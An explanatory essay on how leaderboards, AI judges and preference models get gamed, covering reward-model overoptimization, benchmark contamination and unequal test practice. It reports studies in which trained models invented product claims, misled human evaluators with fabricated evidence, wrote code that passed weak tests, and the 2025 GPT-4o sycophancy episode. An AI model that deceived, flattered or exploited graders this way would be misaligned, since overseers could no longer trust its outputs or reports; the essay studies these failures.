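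They then tested the models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts written by Arena's visitors. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged each answer against one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers also tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, to see whether any improvement extended beyond Arena's prompts.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Equivalent gap to Llama 3.1 8B, in Arena points | MMLU score |
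|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | −205 | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | −51 | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | −1 | 65.9% |

The third column converts the win rates to Arena's scale. Most of the improvement came with the first 30% of Arena data. Singh and colleagues made little effort to optimize the training, so they regard the gains as a lower bound on what a developer could achieve.

Old Arena data might help partly because visitors repeat themselves. The researchers examined 197,217 single-turn conversations that Cohere received from the site between November 2024 and April 2025. On average, about 20% of a month's prompts were duplicates or near-duplicates. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. The topics were also unevenly spread. One sample of 33,000 conversations had dozens of questions about Star Trek and none that mentioned Chaucer.

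LMArena replied that the experiment doesn't support any claim about Arena itself, since ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge and no human votes. Singh and colleagues had chosen it because its results have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's rankings. But that figure comes from models that developers had built in many different ways, so it doesn't guarantee that a change that raises GPT-4o's ratings of a model will raise human voters' ratings equally. Training on Arena data could break the correlation, which would be an example of causal Goodhart. Measuring the effect on Arena would require entering the three models there.

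Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains were specific to Arena. The MMLU scores are only weak evidence for this. Training on real conversations might make a model better at answering everyday requests without teaching it any more law or chemistry, and its users would benefit even though its MMLU score stayed the same. The experiment does show that Arena data can greatly improve a small model's results on Arena-style prompts when an AI is the judge. A better test would use new prompts from people who don't visit Arena, and judges who check whether the answers are correct. Until someone runs one, it will be unclear how much of the improvement comes from answers that are more appealing without being better.

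### AI judges

AI judges are much cheaper than human voters, but they have biases of their own. AlpacaEval, one of the first popular leaderboards of this kind, has a model compare each system's answers with those of a fixed reference system. The judge tended to favour long answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) uses a regression, much like Arena's style control, to estimate the result without the influence of length. The formula limits the effect of extreme differences in length, so the adjustment for an enormously long answer is little larger than for a very long one.

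The correction brought AlpacaEval's results closer to Arena's. Since Arena's voters also like long answers, this suggests that the AI judge had been giving length more weight than people do. But agreement with Arena can't show that either ranking measures usefulness accurately, because a judge that made the same mistakes as the voters would also agree with them.

AI judges can also give high scores to replies that a person would see at once don't answer the question. In 2024 researchers showed that a program could score highly on leaderboards that use AI judges by giving every prompt the same uninformative reply, which they had designed to confuse the judge.

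An AI judge may be more reliable when it checks a specific event. Since June 2026, Arena has run a separate leaderboard for models working as agents, which uses signals from the work itself, such as whether users download the files or express disapproval. Another signal is command-line errors, which Arena first detected with simple rules. These rules flagged some correct tests and empty searches as failures and missed some real errors. In October 2026, Arena replaced them with an AI judge that considers the purpose and outcome of each command.

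These signals track usefulness more closely than a vote on two answers, because the user has begun to rely on the result, but they can still reward the wrong thing. Until September 2026, Arena's score for how well a model responds to correction counted only cases where a user had corrected the model. Making more mistakes therefore gave a model more chances to earn credit, while a model that got everything right the first time earned none.

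### Models trained to win over an audience

The strongest evidence that competing for approval can reduce honesty comes from an experiment that didn't involve leaderboards. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. ("Moloch" refers to an essay about competition that leaves everyone worse off.) The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from political candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles.

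The training worked as follows:

1. The model writes two messages about the same product, candidate or article.
2. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini with different character descriptions, comment on the messages and choose one.
3. The researchers train the model to produce the message that the majority preferred, along with the reasoning that led to it.
4. In a second version of the method, called text feedback, the model also learns to predict the audience's comments.

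For each task, El and Zou used 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. They then had the trained models compete against the originals. With text feedback, Qwen won 50.5% of the contests in sales, 53.0% in elections and 57.5% on social media. Llama won 55.9%, 54.9% and 52.4%, respectively.

They also had GPT-4o check each message against its source for harmful content. The table shows the percentage of messages it flagged before training and after training with text feedback.

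| What GPT-4o flagged | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Populist language in campaign statements | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

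Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one example, the original model's pitch for a watch case didn't include the material. After training with text feedback, the model called the case "soft and flexible silicone", although silicone wasn't in the product description. A customer who learned the truth might well have chosen differently, so the claim made the pitch more appealing but not more useful. Populist language is harder to classify. El and Zou count it as harmful because it oversimplifies and divides, but they accept that it can express what people really feel, and a well-informed voter might still prefer it.

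The effects sound larger in the paper's summary than in its table because the summary reports relative increases. The 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media is an increase for Qwen from about 17 flagged posts in 1,024 to about 49. That is still a serious change, but the 39.6% rise in Qwen's misrepresentation is only about four extra pitches, and Llama's disinformation on social media fell by more than a quarter. The summary also combines results from different training runs. For instance, it lists Llama's 4.9-point gain in elections alongside increases in disinformation and populism from a run in which Qwen gained only 2.4 points.

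The rates also depend on GPT-4o's accuracy. When the researchers checked 100 of its decisions by hand, they agreed with 88. They found no false alarms among the ten honest sales pitches in that sample, but ten are too few to rule out a small error rate. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged 1% of honest pitches, that would account for almost half of the 2.3% of Llama's pitches it flagged before training. The researchers ran the check three times for each figure, but those runs don't show how much the results would change if someone trained the models again.

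El and Zou repeated the experiment with a different simulated audience, whose members they described by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of by life story. The trained models again won more often, and misrepresentation and populist language again increased. On average, however, disinformation in elections didn't change, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The audience therefore partly determines what a model learns from competition.

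Simulated customers were a good guide to people's choices when researchers showed human participants pairs of product descriptions and asked which would make them more likely to buy. The participants chose the trained Llama's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, compared with 55.9% in the simulation. The human test didn't cover elections or social media.

The simulation also didn't let anyone find out whether the descriptions were true. El and Zou point out that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalize invented facts, which might reduce the incentive to deceive. A real seller that described a plastic case as silicone would also have to deal with returns and bad reviews. The simulation ended when the customer chose a product, just as a comparison between two chatbots ends when the user votes.

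## Preference-model scores under optimization

A preference model trained on people's votes reproduces their preference for length and formatting, and also has errors of its own. These errors may hardly matter when the model ranks ordinary answers, but they matter much more under optimization, because it favours the highest-scoring answers, which the model is most likely to have overrated.

Suppose that one answer in 1,000 is useless but gets a higher score than any good answer. In a test on random pairs of answers, about 0.2% would include a useless one, so the preference model could still have high accuracy. A developer who generates ten answers and keeps the top scorer would get a useless one about 1% of the time. This rises to about 10% with 100 answers and 63% with 1,000, although the preference model is the same in every case.

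Such flaws can come from accidental patterns in the training data. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a preference model that learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. They can also come from real patterns that hold only up to a point. If longer answers were better in all the comparisons raters saw, the preference model may keep adding points for length long after a rater would have stopped reading.

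### Best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning

In best-of-n selection, the chatbot writes n answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. This leaves the chatbot unchanged, whereas reinforcement learning trains it to produce high-scoring answers more often.

Researchers measure how far the answers have moved from the starting model's with the KL divergence:

KL = average of log(new probability of an answer / old probability)

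The average is over the answers that the optimized system gives. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and a KL of 0 means that nothing has changed. For best-of-n selection, the KL depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

To derive this, let u be the fraction of the chatbot's possible answers that score lower than a particular answer. That answer wins only if the other n − 1 candidates all score lower, which has probability uⁿ⁻¹, and the answer has n chances to be among the candidates. Selection therefore makes the answer n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as it was in a single draw. The logarithm of this factor is log n + (n − 1) log u. Among winning answers, log u averages −1/n, which gives the formula.

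### The gold-model experiment

Tracking true quality during optimization would take a huge number of human votes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by letting a preference model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people. They treated this "gold" model's scores as true quality. The experiment had four steps:

1. A chatbot with 1.2 billion parameters wrote pairs of answers, and the gold model picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs.
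2. The researchers trained smaller preference models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these choices.
3. They optimized the chatbot's answers against each smaller model, using best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning.
4. They scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimization. With d = √KL and the starting chatbot's gold score set to 0, two simple curves fitted the results:

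best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimization lowers it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β, where the gold score is α²/4β. (One caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/2β as the peak score.) At twice that distance, or four times the KL, the whole gain is gone. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls more gradually.

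The table shows a best-of-n curve with invented values of α = 0.8 and β = 0.2. The curve peaks at d = 2, or about 150 candidates.

| Candidates (n) | KL in nats | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.53 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, then found that it also predicted results for up to 60,000. This is much better evidence for the formula than a good fit to data they already had.

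Larger preference models were harder to overoptimize, with β falling smoothly as their size grew. Training on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, preference models of every size did little better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter chatbot started out better than the smaller one and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain, so KL is a poor way to compare how hard different methods have optimized.

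Ordinary random noise in the scores can't explain the fall, because with only such noise, higher-scoring answers would still be better on average. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that optimization produces answers unlike those in the comparisons used to train the preference model, so its scores for them are no longer reliable.

One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 candidates, a small preference model picked "A sponge". From 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, which it scored almost four times as high as the sponge, while the score from the larger "gold" model fell from 0.48 to −0.34. From 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, above the sponge. Most people would prefer the sponge, which shows the experiment's main limitation. It measures how far the small model's scores depart from the gold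 model's, but not how far the gold model's scores depart from people's judgments.

Some methods skip the separate preference model and train the chatbot directly on pairs of better and worse answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found the same rise and fall with three such methods, using GPT-4 to judge summaries of Reddit posts. When the chatbot could move far from its starting point, it often performed best after a quarter of the training data. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that the pattern is consistent across training methods and model sizes.

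### How far a set of comparisons can take a model

Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the most KL divergence that the developer allows, the achievable gain in quality grows roughly as

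√min(log M, K)

Whichever of the two is smaller limits the gain. With little optimization, more data doesn't help, and with little data, more optimization doesn't help.

In the proof, answers are random draws whose true quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For a given prompt, a fraction p of all answers is relevant, and the developer has to pick one of them using only the comparisons. Two separate arguments put an upper bound on the average gain over the starting model.

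The first limit comes from the divergence. The starting model chooses answers independently of their quality, so the quality of its chosen answers also follows the normal distribution. Raising the average of a normal distribution by g standard deviations requires a divergence of at least g²/2 nats, whatever method the developer uses. A divergence of at most K nats therefore allows a gain of at most σ√(2K).

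The other limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to any one prompt. The developer learns nothing about the other answers and can only expect them to be average. Even with perfect knowledge of the answers in the data, the developer could do no better than pick the best of about 2pM random draws. The best of many normal draws improves very slowly as their number grows, and the gain is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

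Aouad and colleagues also show that a developer can get close to these limits. The developer takes about √(2M) answers and compares every pair to learn their full order. For each prompt, the developer then picks the best relevant answer that the divergence budget allows. If raters sometimes make mistakes, ranking the answers by their share of wins works nearly as well once there are enough comparisons.

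The researchers tested the rule in an updated version of the gold-model experiment. A preference model with 70 billion parameters stood in for people, and the preference models that learned from its choices had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. The researchers collected 300 pairs of answers for each of 1,000 prompts by Arena visitors, and trained the smaller models on between 600 and all 300,000 of these comparisons. They then had a chatbot write 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest average gold score that any amount of selection achieved.

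These peak scores closely followed a straight line in √log M. For the smallest preference model, that line explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. Across all ten combinations of model size, optimization method and noisy or noiseless labels, a line in √log M explained between 94.7% and 99.2%. The fit remained close even when random noise had reversed a third of the labels.

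The experiment clearly shows that returns to data diminish steeply, but the square root is less certain. A line in log M without the square root explained 99.0% of the variance for the smallest model, and it fit slightly better than the proposed formula when the labels were noisy. The two formulas are hard to tell apart because √log M only rises from 2.5 to 3.6 over the range of the experiment. For the larger preference models, the square-root formula fit better by a statistically significant margin. The gold scores for individual prompts weren't exactly normal, so the rule seems to hold even when its assumptions aren't exactly met.

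The rule implies that extra comparisons of the same kind soon add little. The upper limit on the gain is 3.9 standard deviations with 1,000 comparisons relevant to a prompt, and only 5.4 with a million. A developer should therefore allow more optimization as the data grows, but at most about 2.3 extra nats for each tenfold increase in comparisons. For best-of-n selection, this means the number of candidates should grow no faster than the number of comparisons.

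Developers can't use the theory to determine exactly where to stop. With 100,000 comparisons and 1% of answers relevant to each prompt, the upper limit on the gain stops rising at 7.6 nats, or about 5,400 candidates, while the gain that Aouad and colleagues can guarantee stops rising at 1.5 nats, or about 12 candidates. Nobody knows p, the share of relevant answers, for a real chatbot. The theory also predicts a plateau rather than a fall because it assumes an ideal preference model that discounts every score correctly for uncertainty. Real preference models don't, so going too far can reduce quality as well as waste effort.

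### Rare but very large errors

During training, developers often subtract a penalty from the preference model's score for KL divergence, a measure of how far the chatbot has moved from its starting point. They hope that a chatbot that stays close to that point can't do much harm. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that whether this works depends on how common very large scoring errors are. Huge errors practically never happen when the error distribution has light tails, as the normal distribution does, but they are much more common, though still rare, when it has heavy tails.

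In the light-tailed example, the preference model's errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1. In the heavy-tailed example, it overrates one answer in x² by at least x points. If training raises the share of answers overrated by at least x points to 1 in x, the average score rises by at least one point without any improvement in quality. The table shows the divergence required to raise the share this much.

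| Size of error (x) | New share of overrated answers | KL with heavy tails | KL with light tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.14 nats | 5 nats |
| 100 | 1% | 0.036 nats | 50 nats |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.006 nats | 500 nats |

If the preference model's errors have heavy tails, the chatbot can gain a point with almost no KL divergence by giving an absurdly overrated answer one time in a thousand. It could gain a hundred points with almost as little divergence through even larger errors, so a KL penalty hardly discourages this. If the tails are light, exploiting large errors takes too much divergence. The smallest divergence that gains a point from errors then comes from making all answers slightly more overrated, and it is at least half a nat.

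Kwa and colleagues prove that when a preference model's errors are heavy-tailed, a chatbot can reach an arbitrarily high score while barely diverging from the original model and without becoming more useful. If the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to quality, relaxing the penalty on divergence lets true quality rise without limit. This fits El-Mhamdi and Hoang's earlier result that long tails make Goodhart's law more severe.

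To find out which case is realistic, Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two open preference models. The larger one's scores for 16,000 chatbot answers looked roughly normally distributed. They then searched for text with unusually high scores. Giving the best text they found 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of about 13 nats and raised the average score by only about 0.02 points. Both results suggest light tails, at least for these two models.

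Light tails alone don't make a preference model safe, because the reassuring theorem also requires the model's errors to be unrelated to answer quality. Kwa and colleagues accept that this condition is probably false in practice. For example, a preference model that overrates confident answers makes its largest errors on those that are wrong. The fall in gold scores that Gao and colleagues observed also suggests that errors and quality are related. A developer can rule out heavy tails by capping the score, which limits how much any answer can be overrated.

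### Training that wins over people

In the gold-model experiments, the model standing in for people always gave lower scores when quality fell, but real people might miss the decline. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two small models of the time. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. After the models were trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, people judged whether the answers and programs were correct, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program. The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program, and they earned more for correct judgments.

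| Task and source of training scores | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, model of judgments on this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, model of Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The answers were correct hardly more often after training than before. The question-answering model had become better at making up evidence and arguing consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few tests that people thought to run. Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs written after training than on those written before, so they hadn't become careless.

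Collecting more of the same votes wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the evaluators were wrong more often. But the models had only about 7 billion parameters, and the evaluators worked alone under time limits. Newer models have more knowledge, and people with more time or better tools might catch more errors. The experiment shows that training on approval can cause this problem, but it doesn't measure how often that happens today.

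In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check.

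OpenAI's update did well in automated tests before launch, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the users' reaction. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after finishing the release. The company now says it will block a launch over behaviour problems even when user comparisons look good.

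OpenAI made several changes at once and described its explanation as an early assessment, so it is unclear how much the thumbs ratings contributed. The case does show that a comparison between two versions can favour the worse one. Users judged single answers, and the harm of constant agreement may only become clear after many conversations.

### What the remedies achieve

Limiting divergence from the starting model acts mainly like stopping training early. When Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty, training settled sooner, but the gold score at any given divergence was no better than without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on the details of the training setup. A limit can prevent a fall in quality if the developer sets it near the peak, but it also blocks good answers that are far from the starting model's.

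*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, recommends averaging the scores of several preference models, known as an ensemble, to reduce the influence of errors peculiar to any one model. The benefit depends on how many errors the models share. Averaging five models with independent errors reduces the variance of the error by 80%, but if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the reduction is only 40%. If all five learned from the same data to favour apologies, averaging wouldn't remove that bias. Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles and concluded, in the title of a 2023 paper cited by Aouad and colleagues, that they "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

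Pessimistic scoring subtracts points from answers whose scores are uncertain. Suppose several preference models give one answer an average score of 2.0 but disagree widely (standard deviation 1.5), and give another an average of 1.6 with little disagreement (standard deviation 0.2). Subtracting one standard deviation leaves 0.5 and 1.4, so the second answer ranks higher. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao that training on ordinary scores can fail where training on pessimistic ones succeeds, provided the comparisons cover the right kinds of answer. Pessimism can't help when the models agree on a wrong score, and it can also penalize good answers for being unusual.

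Fresh comparisons address the cause more directly, because people judge the answers that the chatbot gives now instead of those it gave before training. If a developer divides the same total distance d into k rounds and retrains the preference model before each one, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts an extra gain in gold score of

β × d × log k

This is a prediction. Taken literally, it means that four rounds could reach four times the peak gain of one round, but the researchers expect the formula to break down with too many rounds. They did measure the value of new data in a simpler setting. Training a preference model four times on the same comparisons didn't improve the final gold score, while training it once on four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

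Aouad and colleagues' rule, which predicts small gains from extra data, may not apply to this remedy. All their comparisons were of answers from the original chatbot, and their theory assumes that the developer chooses the pairs without knowing which answers are good. Fresh comparisons concentrate on answers that already seem good, where the preference model's mistakes do the most damage. The researchers leave this case for future work. Fresh comparisons wouldn't fix the problem that Wen and colleagues found, though, because people would approve of the misleading answers again.

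For tasks with a definite right answer, a developer can replace the preference model with a check for correctness. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness, the models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people much less often. This is the clearest measured improvement from any of these remedies, but it requires a thorough check. The misleading programs also came from training on a check, which used only the two simplest tests for each problem, out of an average of 34. A weak check is still only a proxy for correctness, and advice, essays and conversation often have nothing definite to check.

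### Do rankings of preference models predict training results?

Developers who don't want to build their own preference model can choose one from a leaderboard. *RewardBench* (2024), the first widely used leaderboard for preference models, gives each model prompts about conversation, reasoning and safety, each with a better and a worse answer, and counts how often the model scores the better answer higher. This measures how well a preference model ranks a fixed set of answers, but a developer usually wants to know what will happen when a chatbot trains on the preference model's scores.

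In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) trained nine copies of Meta's chatbot Llama 3.1 8B, each with a different leading preference model, and entered them on Arena for people to vote on. After 12,190 votes, the best copy had 1,216 points, the worst had 1,172, and the original chatbot had 1,178. Four of the nine copies scored slightly below the original, though within the margin of error.

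Among the nine models that Frick and colleagues chose, all near the top of RewardBench, a higher position went with a lower Arena score. They didn't include lower-ranked models, so the result is no reason for developers to pick from the bottom of the list. With nine models, a correlation must also be stronger than about 0.67 in either direction to be statistically significant. Still, the ranking was of little use for choosing between leading models, which is what most of its readers want to do.

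Frick and colleagues built their own test from Arena votes and questions with known answers. Its best predictor was a preference model's accuracy in its weakest category of prompt, with a correlation of up to 0.80. This makes sense if any weakness can be exploited during training, however high the average accuracy. But they tried many measures on only nine preference models, so the best measure probably looks better than it is. Even without this bias, a correlation of 0.8 from nine models could reflect a true value of 0.3. The two most successful preference models also came from a project that Frick had worked on, although the voters didn't know which chatbot was which.

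Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) made the test harder in *RewardBench 2*, with 1,865 mostly new prompts and usually one good answer among four. They found that the test's value depends on how a developer uses the preference model. When 113 preference models each chose the best of 16 answers to questions from other tests, their RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of their choices. The best of 16 is only 1.8 nats from the chatbot's ordinary answers, so this use is close to what the test measures.

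The scores were much less useful for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained a chatbot with 17 different preference models. The weakest gave worse results, but those that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 worked about equally well. Some preference models with top scores hardly improved the chatbot because they came from a different model family than the chatbot or had been trained on different kinds of prompts. The researchers advise developers to apply the recipe behind a high-ranking preference model to their own chatbot instead of using the preference model itself.

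Preference models with nearly identical scores can have opposite effects on the chatbots trained with them. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which both write out their reasons before choosing an answer. They scored within 0.6 points of each other on three tests, including RewardBench 2. When the researchers trained the same chatbot with each model, the training score rose steadily both times. With Qwen3-14B, the chatbot kept improving on tests of general ability, science, coding and following instructions, but with RRM-32B its performance collapsed.

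Lai and colleagues think the difference lies in the reasons preference models give for their choices. A preference model may correctly choose a kind reply over a cold one, but give the kind reply's bullet points as the reason. A chatbot trained on such choices may learn to add bullet points instead of kindness. On RewardBench 2, 36.7% of RRM-32B's correct choices came with a wrong reason, compared with 20.1% for Qwen3-14B. The researchers then trained preference models to get both the choice and the reason right, and report that chatbots trained with these models improved more consistently.

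This explanation is plausible, but a single pair of preference models can't establish it, and the reasons a model writes down may not have determined its choice. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also wrote most of the reference reasons and judged whether the models' reasons matched them. Gemini 3 Pro had the fewest wrong reasons of any model, at 1.7% on RewardBench 2, as expected when its reasons were largely compared with its own.

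Competition may also have affected the preference-model leaderboards. Malik and colleagues compared preference models' scores on the old and new versions of RewardBench. The two sets of scores agreed less closely for other developers' models than for the team's own, which it hadn't tuned to either version. The team sees this as a possible sign that developers had been optimizing for the old version. But the team's models were much more alike, which alone could have made their scores agree more closely.

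## Preparing for the test and whether the order survives

Malik and colleagues suspected that developers had been optimizing for the first RewardBench, and the same suspicion can apply to any test with fixed questions. Developers can prepare for such a test in several ways, not all of which are cheating.

Test questions can leak into a model's training data. This often happens by accident, because developers train on text from the internet, which contains many tests and their answers. A leak changes the order of a ranking if some developers' data contains more of the test than others'. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call on developers to report how much their training data overlaps with tests, because most don't publish this and outsiders can't see the data.

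A developer can also train a model on the type of task without using the test's own questions, for example by giving it thousands of other multiple-choice questions. This breaks no rule and may teach the model something useful, but it changes the order if some models get more practice than others.

Developers can tune against a test by scoring many versions of a model on it and keeping whatever works best. Part of the gain is luck, as it is when developers test private variants on Arena. Rivals who tune equally hard should gain about the same amount.

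Lastly, a model can exploit a faulty grader. Wen and colleagues' programs, for example, passed two simple checks without being correct. The order then depends partly on which models happen to find the fault.

### ImageNet and Kaggle

The best evidence that a ranking can survive heavy competition comes from image recognition. For about a decade, researchers competed to classify the same test images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, most accurately. Many people expected the published scores to partly reflect tuning to those images. To check this, Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test images with the original procedure in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). The models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new images, but their ranking stayed almost the same.

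Models that did better on the old images led by slightly more on the new ones. Tuning can't easily explain this, because a lead that came from tuning should have shrunk on images that nobody had tuned for. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably just a little harder.

Machine learning contests on the website Kaggle provide a more direct check on repeated tuning. Contestants can submit many entries and see their scores on one part of the test data, but a separate part decides the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), by Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues, compared scores on the two parts across more than a hundred contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

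Language models may be different. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) point out in *Leaderboard Incentives* that older tests came with a fixed training set, so every competitor trained on the same data. On ImageNet, for example, competitors were about equally prepared and differed mainly in their methods. A test for language models usually consists only of questions, and developers choose their own training data, so a model can score higher than a rival just because its data looked more like the test.

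Moritz Hardt, a co-author of that paper, has also written about rankings that combine many language tasks. *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) summarizes his view that these rankings are much less stable than ImageNet's and that adding weak models can reorder them.

This can happen when a ranking uses the average win rate, which is the share of other models that a model beats on a task, averaged over all tasks. Suppose a test has five tasks. Model A beats model B on three of them and loses on two, so A leads by 60% to 40%. Then a weak model, C, enters and comes last on the three tasks A wins, but finishes between B and A on the other two. A's average stays at 60%, because it beats both rivals on three tasks and neither on two. B now beats C on every task, which raises B's average to 70% and puts it first, although neither A nor B has changed.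 B's developer would therefore have a reason to enter C.

### Practice on the type of question

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied unequal practice on MMLU and GSM8K, two of the most influential tests of 2022 to 2024. They tested 56 base models (models not yet turned into chatbots) and compared those from before November 2023 with those from after. Around that date, developers began to report practices such as adding question-and-answer examples to the main training data.

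Newer models also tend to have had more computing power behind them, so the researchers fitted a formula that separates the two effects:

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN

Here r is the accuracy of random guessing, C is the computation used in the main training, and c is the point at which models start to do better than guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computation. This lead was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

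The researchers then gave all the models the same extra training, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests to prepare them for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems to prepare them for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones. The gap shrank to about half a point on both tests, too little to be statistically significant.

They also showed that practice alone can produce a lead of this size. When they gave the extra training only to copies of the older models, the copies scored 9 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K. When they then gave both groups the extra training, the difference disappeared.

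The researchers changed the question format to test whether leaked questions could explain the newer models' lead. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt lists four options and the model picks one. In the other, the prompt contains only the question, and the tester takes as the model's answer the option to which it gives the highest probability. The table shows the gap between newer and older models in percentage points.

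| Test | Model doesn't see the options | Multiple choice | Multiple choice, after equal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7 | 0.5 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 0.1 | 12 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 1.2 | 11 | 0.9 |

Only the gaps in the middle column are statistically significant. ARC and HellaSwag normally use the format without options, so memorizing their questions should have helped the newer models in that format, but it didn't. The newer models seem to have been better at multiple choice without knowing more.

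Unequal practice also affected comparisons between developers. Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models looked clearly better than Meta's Llama 2 models, and better still than Pythia, an older research series that did no better than guessing on either test. After equal practice, all three families performed about equally well relative to the computation used to train them.

The original order would have misled someone comparing the developers' training methods, but it was less misleading for someone who planned to use the models as they were. Skill at multiple choice has little value outside tests, but a model may well learn some mathematics from 600,000 problems. Comparing models at equal training computation also hides an advantage of the newer ones. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that Llama 3 8B performs about as well as Llama 2 70B, which took a similar amount of computation to train but is much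 more expensive to run.

Even smaller details of format can change the order. Testers often show a model a few solved examples before each question, and Su and colleagues changed only the character that separated these examples. Across 30 characters, the MMLU scores of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters varied by 18 to 29 points. The researchers could put any of the three first by changing the character. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 79% with one character and 33% with another.

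These are extremes, and GPT-4o's average across all the characters was 69%. But every model received the same separators, so a tester can treat them all identically and still choose, perhaps unknowingly, which one wins.

### Leaked answers and faulty graders in coding tests

Leaks and faulty grading can also reinforce each other, as they did in SWE-bench Verified, the test of 500 software problems. OpenAI created this version in 2024 but has stopped reporting results on it, and explains the decision in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

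For each problem, a model is given a description and the code, and then the grader runs tests that the model hasn't been shown. Some of these tests check details missing from the description. In one problem, the tests load a function called get_annotation, but that name isn't in the description, so many correct solutions fail.

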